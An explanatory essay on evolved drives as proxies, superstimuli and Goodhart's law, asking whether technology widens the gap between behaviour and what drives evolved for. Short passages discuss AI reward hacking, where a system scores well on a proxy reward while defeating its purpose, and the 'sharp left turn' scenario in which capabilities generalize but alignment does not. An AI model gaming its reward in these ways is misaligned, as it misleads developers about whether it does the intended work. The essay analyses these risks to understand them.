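# Does technological power widen the gap between human behavior and what evolved drives once tracked?

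## What are evolved proxies, and how can behavior drift from what they tracked?

Humans and other animals rarely pursue survival and reproduction directly. They pursue warmth, sweet food, sex, company and rank, and for most of evolutionary history the individuals who obtained these things also tended to live longer and raise more young. Each of these things is an evolved *proxy*, which an animal seeks because it usually accompanied something else, as sweetness accompanied calories. A proxy's *function* is what it tracked in the environment where it evolved, such as nutrition, safety or offspring. The link between a proxy and its function can weaken, and several writers argue that each gain in technology weakens it further.

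### Why selection leaves drives and not a wish to spread genes

*Fitness* is how well an organism passes on its genes relative to others. Biologists call it inclusive fitness when the measure also counts genes passed on through relatives. For example, a woman who helps her sister raise children adds to her own fitness, since the sisters share genes. An animal could not choose its meals by working out how each one would affect its fitness. Its grandchildren arrive decades too late to teach it what to eat today, and no sense organ detects how common a gene is. Early humans didn't even have the concept of a gene. A taste receptor for sweetness requires none of this knowledge, and as long as sweet things are mostly nourishing, it leads to much the same meals as that calculation would.

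Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls the mechanism a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. Natural selection by itself works through death and failure to breed, so an animal that eats a poisonous berry leaves no young. An animal that finds bitterness unpleasant spits the berry out before it is poisoned. Its dislike of the taste stands in for selection by stopping the harmful behavior inside the animal before selection acts from outside.

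A proxy can be wrong, as in Heylighen's example of a sweet fruit that is poisonous. Selection removes lineages that make such mistakes systematically, and over time it has added further selectors to the crude early ones. Pain makes an animal withdraw from thorns, while sight and memory let it avoid the bush altogether. On this account, the errors that remain should mostly be rare, minor or recent. Heylighen also stresses that the many selectors never feed into a single overall score. If he is right, the animal has no place where it calculates fitness and could detect that a sweet taste was misleading.

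Most accounts explain the sweet tooth as an adaptation for getting energy, but Ramirez (1990), in *Why Do Sugars Taste Good?*, called the preference's evolutionary origin "enigmatic" because sugars have rather low nutritional value and animals lack specific tastes for other nutrients they need more. Claims about a proxy's function are inferences about the past, and some are better supported than others.

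### Sweetness without sugar

Sugar has about 4 kilocalories per gram, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers make sucralose, sold as Splenda, by replacing three of the hydrogen-oxygen groups in a sugar molecule with chlorine, according to Food Standards Australia New Zealand. The FDA's *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food* lists sucralose as about 600 times as sweet as table sugar. People cannot digest it, so it adds no calories.

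The FDA treats a packet of sweetener as equal to two teaspoons of sugar, or about 8 grams, which supplies some 32 kilocalories. About 13 milligrams of sucralose provide the same sweetness and no energy. Store-bought packets do contain a little energy, because 13 milligrams would be awkward to spoon and makers add maltodextrin, a starchy powder, for bulk, as VPM's *An FDA Guide to Sweeteners on the Market* (2006) notes. Even a digestible sweetener can supply very little energy. Aspartame has about the same energy per gram as sugar but is 200 times as sweet, so 40 milligrams can replace the sugar while supplying less than a fifth of a kilocalorie.

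The *proxy gap* is the difference between how well a behavior satisfies a proxy and how well it serves the proxy's function. Adding sugar to a drink increases both sweetness and energy, but adding sucralose increases sweetness with almost no energy, so nearly all of the satisfaction it gives is part of the gap. *Exploitation* of a proxy means raising its satisfaction without a matching gain in its function. It need not be deliberate, so someone who has a diet drink without knowing it contains a sweetener exploits the proxy as fully as the chemist who made the sweetener.

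A candy bar does supply energy, but in a concentration of sugar, salt and fat that no wild food offers. It is a *superstimulus*, an object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. *Superstimuli*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, adds that such objects are detrimental to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. That clause is better left out, because evidence, rather than a definition, should settle whether a given superstimulus does harm.

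The same entry quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the candy bar as a point in the space of tastes "that wasn't in the training dataset". He borrows the phrase from machine learning, which uses the term *distribution shift* for a change between the conditions that shaped or trained a system and those in which it acts. A supermarket shopper's taste buds may work exactly as a forager's did, but the foods available are different.

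### Tinbergen's gulls

The idea of a superstimulus comes from animal experiments, the best known of which are by the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Around 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly resembled a gull.

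They published no statistical test of the effect. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested it statistically in a related species. She gave incubator-hatched chicks 30 seconds with each model. In one experiment, with 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks on average and a card model of an adult's head drew 17.1. In two others, with 22 chicks each, the averages were 20.9 and 10.4, then 22.0 and 20.1. The last difference was small enough to be chance. So the effect is real, but its size ranged from almost nothing to a doubling. Ross-Smith suspects that the chicks in the third experiment were already pecking about as fast as they could, since most of the models in it shared several features with the rod. This doesn't explain why the plain head also did so well.

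Her other results help explain how a superstimulus works. When she added the rod's features to the model head one at a time, white stripes raised the count most, from 10.4 to 17.1. A red bill raised it to 13.9, though that increase was not statistically significant, and a longer or thinner bill made hardly any difference. Exaggeration also had a limit, as chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick and somewhat less at rods of 10 or 12.

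Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith built a model of that view, but it attracted no more pecks than the ordinary profile. She found some support for the idea that the rod looks like the worms and small fish that suit a young chick, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. If it is an accident, even a biologist who knew everything about what pecking is for could not have predicted the preference before someone made a rod.

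Textbooks cite another of Tinbergen's gull experiments, on the color of the bill patch, as proof that chicks prefer red. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recounts how ten Cate compared Tinbergen's surviving data sheets at Leiden with his published accounts. In the data, chicks pecked more at a black patch, but the later accounts had moved well away from this result. Tinbergen had blamed his procedure, since he had shown the red model more often than any other, and adjusted his figures. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports tests of both the original experiment and the one that Tinbergen described but never carried out. Chicks pecked most at red only when they saw all the models equally often, so Tinbergen had guessed about right.

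Superstimuli also occur without human technology. Ross-Smith mentions the common cuckoo, whose chick has a large, colorful gape and an intense begging call that seem to stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, although not all studies support this. The foster parents satisfy their drive to feed a begging mouth, but the feeding benefits the cuckoo's genes instead of their own.

### Three things that "the gap" can mean

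People who say that modern life has drifted away from biology may mean different things. Some mean that people satisfy a drive without serving its function, which is the proxy gap defined above. Others mean that people have fewer children than their resources would allow, and still others mean that people behave in ways their ancestors never did.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a mother of four switches from sugar to sucralose in her tea. Measured by function, her behavior changes a great deal, because the sweetness now comes with almost no energy. But she still has four children, and her resemblance to her ancestors barely changes, since no forager drank tea with refined sugar. A wide proxy gap also doesn't prove harm, because the switch that opened it may be good for her if she was taking in more energy than she needed.

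The proxy gap is the main measure here. One can apply it to a single drive and a single product, and it distinguishes cases that the comparison with ancestors treats as the same. Vaccination and diet soda are equally foreign to a forager's life, but vaccination serves the function of staying alive. Using the measure requires knowing the function, and Ramirez's doubts about sweetness show that this knowledge can be uncertain. The number of children gets a separate test because it bears directly on reproduction and because many things besides drives affect it, from the cost of housing to the survival of infants. It is still only a rough guide to fitness, since parents with fewer children may provide better for each, and fitness depends on how many descendants survive and reproduce.

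### What technology makes possible and what people do

The *available extreme* is the strongest satisfaction of a proxy that current technology can supply. It differs from what the average person does, and the difference matters for any claim about a trend because an invention can raise the extreme overnight without changing the average. Suppose that 1,000 people each get one unit of some satisfaction a day, and a new product offers ten. If one person starts using it, the extreme rises tenfold and the average rises by less than 1 percent, while the typical person's day stays the same.

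Sweeteners illustrate the distinction, but their sweetness figures are easy to misread. Saccharin, discovered in 1879, is 200 to 700 times as sweet as sugar. The FDA approved neotame (7,000 to 13,000 times as sweet) in 2002 and advantame (about 20,000 times) in 2014. These multiples compare sweetness by weight, so a manufacturer needs far less advantame than sugar to make a drink equally sweet. Chemistry has increased the amount of sweetness a person can have per calorie, and with sucralose, calories set practically no limit.

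Few people come close to that. The FDA considers it safe for a 60-kilogram person to consume about 23 packets of sucralose every day for life. According to an older FDA article on the approved sweeteners, typical American use was well within such limits. That estimate covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether average use has been rising, but it does show why the existence of an extreme product is weak evidence of how a population behaves.

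Part of the distance between the two comes from *corrections*, which are processes in genes, bodies, people, customs, law or medicine that narrow a proxy gap or limit its harm. Even the gull chicks had a simple correction. In experiments by ten Cate and colleagues, the chicks lost interest in the red-patched model after seeing it too often.

### The corresponding idea for AI

Developers train AI systems on measurable rewards that stand in for what they want. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on the measured objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also use "proxy gap" for the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward. They trace many failures to outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on, a form of distribution shift. The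 parallel does not depend on AI systems having drives of their own. Heylighen denies that they have them but accepts that reward hacking is real. Whether more capable systems do more of it is an empirical question.

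## Who argues that technology widens the gap, and how does the argument run?

Several writers, most of whom work on AI or software, have argued that people will satisfy their drives with less and less of the original benefit as technology advances. They made the case in essays and blog posts, each stressing a different part of it. Together their versions give an argument with five premises:

1. Human drives change slowly, over many generations.
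2. Technology adds options that people did not have when the drives evolved.
3. People tend to choose options that satisfy their drives more strongly, and sellers compete to supply them.
4. The options that satisfy a drive most strongly tend to serve its function poorly.
5. Corrections take longer to arrive than inventions.

If all five hold, the proxy gap widens as technology advances.

### Which premises are empirical

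Only the claim that technology adds options is nearly true by definition, because something that let nobody do anything new would hardly count as an invention.

The argument depends on drives changing slowly, because a drive that updated itself would leave no lasting gap. Whether drives do change slowly is a question for genetics. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines an organism born with the concept of inclusive fitness and the knowledge that fatty foods usually promote it. This organism would never invent cookies or condoms, and it would stop eating fat if it learned that fat no longer helped, whereas a human can learn the same fact and still want cookies.

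How people choose, what sellers offer, and how quickly customs, laws and medicine respond are also empirical questions. The claim that what satisfies a drive most strongly is not what best serves its function is partly statistical, because it concerns how satisfaction and function, which usually rise together, relate at their extremes. But whether the claim holds also depends on the drive. A good winter coat, for example, satisfies the wish for warmth better than a deerskin does and also protects better against the cold.

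The premises about choice and correction matter most for claims about the average person, since new options alone can raise the available extreme.

### Sellers who compete on temptation

Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* that competition makes products more tempting. He begins with at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest. Without competition, a game company might stop well short of that extreme, because a player who loses his job can't pay the subscription. Its most profitable game would be fun for nearly everyone and ruinous for a few. But if making a game 5 percent more addictive could win half of a rival's customers (the percentages are hypothetical), each company would have a reason to go a little further than the last.

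He gives a similar explanation for why taste no longer tracks health. Buyers can taste sugar, salt and fat but not healthfulness, so companies have a stronger incentive to make a candy bar tastier than to make it healthier.

Buyers could refuse, and Yudkowsky grants that humans are unusually good at using abstract thought to override a drive. But he thinks this ability has limits because selection also worked against too much of it. An ancestor with great willpower might have starved himself as a sacrifice to the gods. Yudkowsky adds that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. He gives no evidence for such a supply, but the argument doesn't depend on one, because self-control that evolved to resist ancestral temptations might fail against stronger ones for other reasons.

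The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that people can choose their surroundings as well as their products. Someone who finds candy too tempting can look for a workplace without candy machines. He wrote that economists repeatedly find in their models that such means of self-control are good enough unless people underestimate how much they need them. Another commenter, who had never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of addiction, suggested that a game could lose sales by being too addictive. The market version of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether buyers foresee the harm.

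The argument also needs evidence about ordinary buyers, which the essay doesn't supply. Deaths from gaming show how tempting the most extreme products had become, but Yudkowsky himself called those deaths exceptions. He ends by speculating about birth rates, suggesting that the market offers ever more tempting alternatives to having children while changing diapers stays as unattractive as before. He took this idea from a novel and labels it "fictional evidence".

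### Technology as concentration

The programmer and investor Paul Graham argues that the cause is technological progress itself. In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010), he points out that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated forms of less addictive substances. He defines progress as making things do more of what people want, so the process that turned opium into heroin also cures diseases and improves solar cells. He doubts that a society could slow the harmful part without slowing the rest. Because he thinks progress is accelerating, he expects the world to become more addictive in the 40 years after 2010 than it did in the 40 years before, unless addictive products follow different laws from other technology.

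Graham predicts that what most people do will move further and further from what works best for them, so anyone who lives well will look eccentric. He argues that avoiding new products won't be enough, because old ones change too. He had avoided most addictions, but the internet became addictive while he was already using it. His one example of how slowly customs adapt is cigarettes, which took about 100 years to fall out of favor.

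His list of drugs is weaker evidence than it looks, because he starts from things people already call addictive and finds concentration behind them. To show that concentration generally makes things addictive, he would also have to count the concentrated products that hardly anyone overuses, such as vitamin pills and bouillon cubes.

Graham's standard also differs from the proxy gap, since he contrasts what people want with what they "want to want" and doesn't discuss what any drive evolved for. Heroin usually fails both standards, since it serves no evolved function and many users wish they didn't want it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares treat contraception as a leading example of the gap because it separates sex from offspring. But most people who use it are glad to, so by Graham's standard it is simply good technology.

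### Contraception and growing ability

AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what its designers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked together at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the word to humans by treating natural selection as the designer and inclusive fitness as the intention. Both know that selection has no intentions, and Soares says so explicitly. They use the comparison to show what can happen to a mind that an outside process shaped for one result.

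Soares compares AI development to human evolution in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Early humans ate and had sex without knowing about fitness. Their descendants understand it but still don't eat for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of fitness. Soares expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", when systems begin to work well far outside the areas they were trained in but their alignment doesn't keep up.

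Soares adds a cause that Graham leaves out, people's growing understanding. People who know how conception works can deliberately have sex without having children. According to Soares, they are willing to do so because they never wanted fitness.

Soares tests that last claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Suppose a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that uses reasoning to serve your fitness better. If you worry that potential mates would find you dull, the surgeon will also make you just attractive enough to compensate. A person who wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. The example supports his modest claim that humans regularly trade fitness for other things. It can't show that technology has widened the gap, since a forager might refuse the operation too. Soares says only that what people love and what serves fitness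 are liable to drift apart "as we get further and further from the ancestral savanna".

Yudkowsky and Soares state the trend more directly in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe human desires as proxies of proxies, because flavor once correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction. These proxies fail, they write, "in the presence of more intelligence and more technological options".

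Their first example is the squirrel, which hides nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that winter is coming. The few studies they cite suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts, so an instinct can be wasteful and still get an animal through the winter. Humans, they argue, have gone further and made foods so appealing that the tastiest are unhealthy. Someone who ate only those foods would find it harder to attract a mate and have children.

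Few people eat that way, so the example again shows only what is possible at the extreme. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people's knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what they eat, even against their cravings. This concession is important because chemistry can help a candy maker improve a recipe but can also give customers a reason not to buy the candy. More intelligence widens the gap only if people use it to exploit proxies faster than they use it to correct their behavior.

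### The designer who comes back

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers natural selection a poor analogy for AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he replaces it with Ev, a fictional demigod engineer who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high inclusive fitness. Since fitness is relative, they can't all be above average, so she aims for each person to do about as well as possible given how everyone else behaves.

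Ev gives humans a brain that learns throughout life and built-in rewards and penalties to steer the learning. For example, injury hurts, and sweet food is pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tries out groups of humans in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and returns in 2025.

People have the same evolved design as before, but almost everything they can do with it is new. They still enjoy sweet tastes and sex, but they also eat ice cream, explore video game landscapes without leaving the house, and care about the position of Jupiter. When they dislike an evolved drive, they change it, taking Ozempic for hunger or Adderall for attention.

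Byrnes calls the human case a *self-generated* distribution shift because people created the new conditions themselves. Most other animals that face a distribution shift have it forced on them, for example when the climate cools or a new predator arrives. Some species also change their own conditions on a small scale, as when burrowing animals slowly alter the soil they live in. Humans do it much faster because they generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them without any fixed limit. Inventions help people invent more, so Byrnes sees no point at which the shift would end by itself.

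He also explains why people's abilities keep up with the shift when their drives do not. A bad plan fails in any century, as when a badly designed boat sinks, so people can learn from failure how to do things that nobody has done before. They get no comparable feedback on whether a goal still serves the purpose that Ev had for it. The contrast is less sharp for food, since people can learn from toothache and diabetes that sugar can harm them.

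Byrnes asks readers to assume that 5,000 generations are too few for much new evolution, so the story of Ev can illustrate slow genetic change but isn't evidence for it. Ev's surprise is also different from the proxy gap. Ozempic would surprise her as much as ice cream does, but it may narrow a gap that ice cream helped to open, because it reduces an appetite that often exceeds what the body needs.

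Byrnes does see a direction in some of the surprises. Ice cream, television, social media, puppies, virtual friends and fentanyl all act on human drives "harder and more directly" than what came before. He claims that cultures often drift toward more direct stimulation, given enough time and technology, even though individuals commonly refuse it. He doesn't want to take cocaine himself, for example, and he rejects any theory of learning that implies he must. He makes a partial exception for the social instincts, which he thinks are the source of people's most cherished values, because technology has so far exploited them only a little.

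Byrnes doesn't explain how a culture can drift toward things most of its members turn down, but this could happen if different people accept different things. Suppose each new product attracts one person in ten, and liking one product doesn't make a person more or less likely to like another. After ten products, about 65 percent of people use at least one, although 90 percent refused each. If the same tenth of people takes up all ten products, the figure stays at 10 percent. Whether refusal by individuals protects a society therefore depends partly on how much the groups of users overlap.

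### When competition removes the drives

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, also warns that technology will change human nature, but through nearly the opposite process. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) begins with an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In 1967 Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else but replicate, and the shortest ones copied themselves fastest. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

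Sotala thinks constraints preserve human nature, just as the virus's old environment preserved its genome. People can't copy their minds, merge them with others or hand all their thinking to software. If technology removes these limits, some people will drop the traits that the limits had made useful, and they may outcompete everyone else. He borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which employers copy their best workers' minds, until the most successful minds do only drudgery and no longer care for music, friendship or play.

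In the other versions of the argument, people keep their drives but satisfy them in ways that no longer serve fitness. In Sotala's version, selection continues to reward successful copying and eliminates the drives. His argument doesn't depend on drives changing slowly, and he points out that humans have kept evolving and that fish in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years.

One of his constraints does fit the usual argument. People can't yet edit their desires, and he fears that if they could, they would adjust their brains a little at a time until they were permanently content and did nothing else. But under his own mechanism, people who did that would lose ground to people who didn't, so his two fears can both come true only for different people or at different times.

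### A steady trend or a late break

Graham describes a trend with no clear beginning. He notes that technology was already accelerating in the Neolithic, when farming began, compared with the Paleolithic before it. Some drugs and methods of contraception existed even in Ev's test environment, and Byrnes thinks another 100,000 years would shock her more than the last 100,000 did.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky writes that human behavior stopped tracking inclusive fitness late, when a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst" by the standards of natural selection. This did not happen immediately after farming began, which he places some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. Farming was among the largest technological changes in human history, so on this account even a very large gain in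 technology need not separate behavior from fitness.

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), Sotala returned to the subject and disputed that modern behavior has broken from evolved drives. He argues that sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, and that people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. People today may be weighing the costs of children much as their ancestors did and, like foragers, choosing small families. If so, small modern families result from an old drive operating in new conditions.

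Yudkowsky and Graham disagree over timing partly because they measure different things. Yudkowsky's late break concerns fitness as a whole, while Graham's trend concerns how strongly products attract people. Farming could have given people both larger families and a diet that tasted better than it nourished them. It would then have widened the proxy gap for food without lowering reproductive success.

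In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell uses a different measure and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that human intelligence enormously increased what evolution selects for, and that a species that had lost its alignment would have become too clever to reproduce and died out. This is a good reply to the claim that technology has already disconnected human behavior from reproduction. It is weaker against the narrower claim about proxies, because a species can multiply while many of its members eat, drink and entertain themselves in ways that no longer do them much good.

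## Why would more options separate a proxy from its function?

Part of the argument is statistical. If people pick the option that most satisfies a drive, and technology gives them more options, the proxy and its function diverge to some degree even if no seller tries to exploit the drive. A small model shows how large this effect is and when it does harm.

### Picking the tastiest of many

Suppose a person chooses food by taste alone. Let P, the proxy, be how good a food tastes, and let F, the function, be how well it nourishes. Taste also depends on things unrelated to nourishment, such as crunch or aroma. Let E, the error, be their combined effect, so that P = F + E. Assume that F and E are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average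 food therefore scores 0 for nourishment, and about one food in 44 scores above 2.

The person tries n foods and takes the tastiest. Taste is the sum of two independent standard normals, so it is normal with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winner's taste is therefore, on average, 1.41 times the largest of n standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average largest draw, for n up to 100 million: (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. With 1,000 foods, that average is 3.24, so the winner's taste averages about 4.58.

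F and E have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high total. The expected nourishment, F, is therefore half of the taste, P, or 2.29.

| Foods to choose from | Taste of the tastiest | Its nourishment | Nourishment if the person could choose by it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

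The proxy gap here is the chosen food's taste minus its nourishment, and it grows from 1.09 with ten foods to 3.44 with a million. But the food's nourishment rises by the same amount, so someone who picks by taste from a million foods eats far better than someone who picks from ten. However many foods there are, picking by taste provides about 71 percent of the nourishment that a perfect judge of nourishment would get. A widening gap therefore does not by itself mean harm, since in this model the tastiest foods nourish well, though less well than their taste suggests.

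The even split depends on F and E varying equally. If E had twice the standard deviation of F, only a fifth of P would be nourishment, but nourishment would still rise with n.

It would rise slowly, and so would the gap. Going from 10 foods to 100 adds about 0.7 to each, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page, gives √(2 ln n) as an upper limit on the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so even a modest increase requires a vastly longer list. By this argument, the gap would widen slowly if technology only supplied more options of the old kinds.

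### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Picking the tastiest of n foods is an example of the *regressional* variant, in which choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

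In the model, taste is a worse measure of nourishment among the tastiest foods. Its correlation with nourishment is 0.71 across all foods, but only 0.30 among the tastiest 1 percent and 0.25 among the tastiest 0.1 percent. A shopper comparing only delicious foods would learn little about their nourishment from their taste. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions, this correlation goes to zero as the top group gets smaller, but extremely slowly.

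In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call such a case "benign" because the goal keeps rising while the proxy becomes less informative. They call a case "weak" if the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and "strong" if it falls to its minimum. Their benign result doesn't require the function (F) and the error (E) to be independent. If both are normally distributed and F varies more than E, a link between them changes how fast nourishment rises but not whether it rises. Selection can fail only if something isn't normally distributed.

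### Errors with heavy tails

The error may instead have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. In a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of draws above 4 exceed 5. If the chance that an error exceeds x is instead 1 in x³, about half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and about half of those above 40 exceed 50.

If the errors are normal, a very tasty food most likely combines a fairly high F with a fairly high E. If they are heavy-tailed, one enormous E is enough to make a food very tasty, whatever its F.

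Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this. They consider someone who accepts only options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. This differs slightly from taking the best of n, although a longer list also pushes the winning score up. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The function and the error are independent.
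- The function has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them has almost certainly supplied nearly all of it.
- The function's tail is much lighter than the error's. The chance that F exceeds t must shrink so much faster than the chance that E does that the ratio of the two still goes to zero after multiplication by t to some power greater than 1.

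Under these assumptions, the expected function of the accepted options falls back to its ordinary average as selection becomes extreme. Mild selection by taste improves nourishment, but extreme selection improves it no more than picking foods at random. In a companion theorem, the expected function can rise without limit if the errors have light enough tails and the function has no upper bound.

The decline can start early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors (such as the 1 in x³ rule), a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal may be counterproductive for anyone selecting a smaller group than the top 49 percent. At a correlation of 0.99, they put the limit at the top 14 percent.

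"Catastrophic" here means that choosing no longer brings any benefit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post explaining the result, points out that with independent errors the chosen option is never worse on average than a random one. Heavy tails can therefore make a picky eater's effort useless, but they can't by themselves leave that eater worse nourished than a careless one.

We don't know whether human drives have heavy-tailed errors. Advantame's 20,000-fold sweetness doesn't measure how much people enjoy it, so it may not be the extreme error it looks like. Tinbergen's rod at most roughly doubled the gull chicks' pecking, which is evidence against very heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The limit on how strongly a nervous system can respond may be such a bound.

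One commenter on the blog post found it implausible that error and quality are independent. The commenter argued that proxies usually fail because they work in ordinary conditions but not in others. A smile on a human-looking face is normally a sign of a happy person, but it wouldn't be in a world with more lifelike dolls than people. Kwa and colleagues agree that the independence assumption "seems to be violated in practice", and suspect that a link between error and quality explains why some trained AI models get worse as their scores rise.

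### Benefits that rise and then fall

Choosing the option a person likes most can do harm when the benefit of a thing depends on the dose. Suppose a person's liking for a dose x equals x, with no random error, while the benefit is x − x²/10. At doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the benefits are 0.9, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4, so liking and benefit rise together. If the ancestral environment never offered more than 4, "take the largest dose available" always gave the greatest benefit, and natural selection would not have replaced it.

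The benefit peaks at 2.5 at a dose of 5, falls to zero at a dose of 10, and is minus 20 at a dose of 20. The person likes the dose of 20 four times as much as the dose of 5, but would be much better off taking nothing than taking 20.

The gap between liking and benefit is x²/10, so it widens from the first taste and has reached 2.5 when the benefit peaks. Here too, the gap grows before any harm occurs, so someone who measured only the gap could not tell whether a person had passed the peak.

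Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant *extremal*. An approximation that works in the observed range can fail outside it because terms that were small there become large. In the example, the squared term removes only a tenth of the benefit at a dose of 1 but outweighs everything else beyond 10. In basketball, the tallest professional is rarely the best player but is usually very good, which illustrates the regressional variant. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, illustrates the extremal one, because he needed leg braces to walk.

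*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because data from ordinary conditions may give no sign of them. Our ancestors encountered doses only up to 4, so they could not have learned from experience what happens at 20, and natural selection could not have adapted them to it.

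### Four things technology does

Technology can act on a drive in at least four ways, and each enters these models at a different point.

Technology can concentrate a stimulus, as when distilling turns wine into brandy. In the dose example, this raises x. Concentration may do no harm if people take correspondingly less, or if the old doses were well below the peak.

Technology can also remove a consequence, as contraception separates sex from pregnancy and sucralose separates sweetness from calories. This doesn't require many options, because the technology changes the link between proxy and function directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *causal* variant, and one of their examples is a teacher who raises students' marks by altering the records, although the students have learned nothing more. In such cases the gap can be nearly complete at once, rather than growing slowly as it does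 in the best-of-n model.

A stimulus can become easy to get and constantly available, as gossip does with a phone, without any single dose getting stronger. But the effects of repeated doses can add up, so a product can do harm even when each use looks beneficial on its own. In the dose example, a helping of 2 gives a benefit of 1.6, but if the effects of ten helpings accumulate over a day, the total dose is 20 and the benefit is minus 20.

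Finally, technology speeds up the search for stronger versions. A video app, for example, tests which clips hold viewers longest. This faster search raises n by more than a buyer can see. A shopper who compares ten snacks, each the tastiest of 1,000 trial recipes, is in effect choosing from 10,000 recipes.

Yong, Groome and Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, call the result "hyperselection". They write that poor information and slow trade limited how fast a medieval merchant and his rivals could pursue profit. Recommendation systems now adjust continuously to users' responses, without needing a person to work out what succeeds. Yong and colleagues support their case with examples, from television to football tactics, rather than measurements of how much faster the search has become. They are mainly concerned with a different problem, that everything optimized for the same measures becomes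 alike.

Sellers who run such a search have their own aims, so the *adversarial* variant also applies. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, perhaps a legend, from colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues more broadly that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. Taste is such a measure for food companies. If flavoring costs less than nourishment, they will fill the list with foods that are high in E and ordinary in F, and nourishment will make up less than half of what the shopper tastes. The cuckoo chick's begging call shows that this can happen without technology, but a faster search gives sellers more ways to do it.

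### How the models differ from a person

The chooser in these models always takes the most satisfying option, however much of it he has already had. But people get full and bored, so a second dessert usually appeals less than the first. This especially affects the dose example, because someone who lost interest at a dose of 6 would never take a dose of 20.

The models also assume that drives stay fixed. But exposure can weaken a response, as it did in the chicks that lost interest in a red-patched model, or strengthen it, as when people acquire a taste for coffee. The models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how far a proxy separates from its function.

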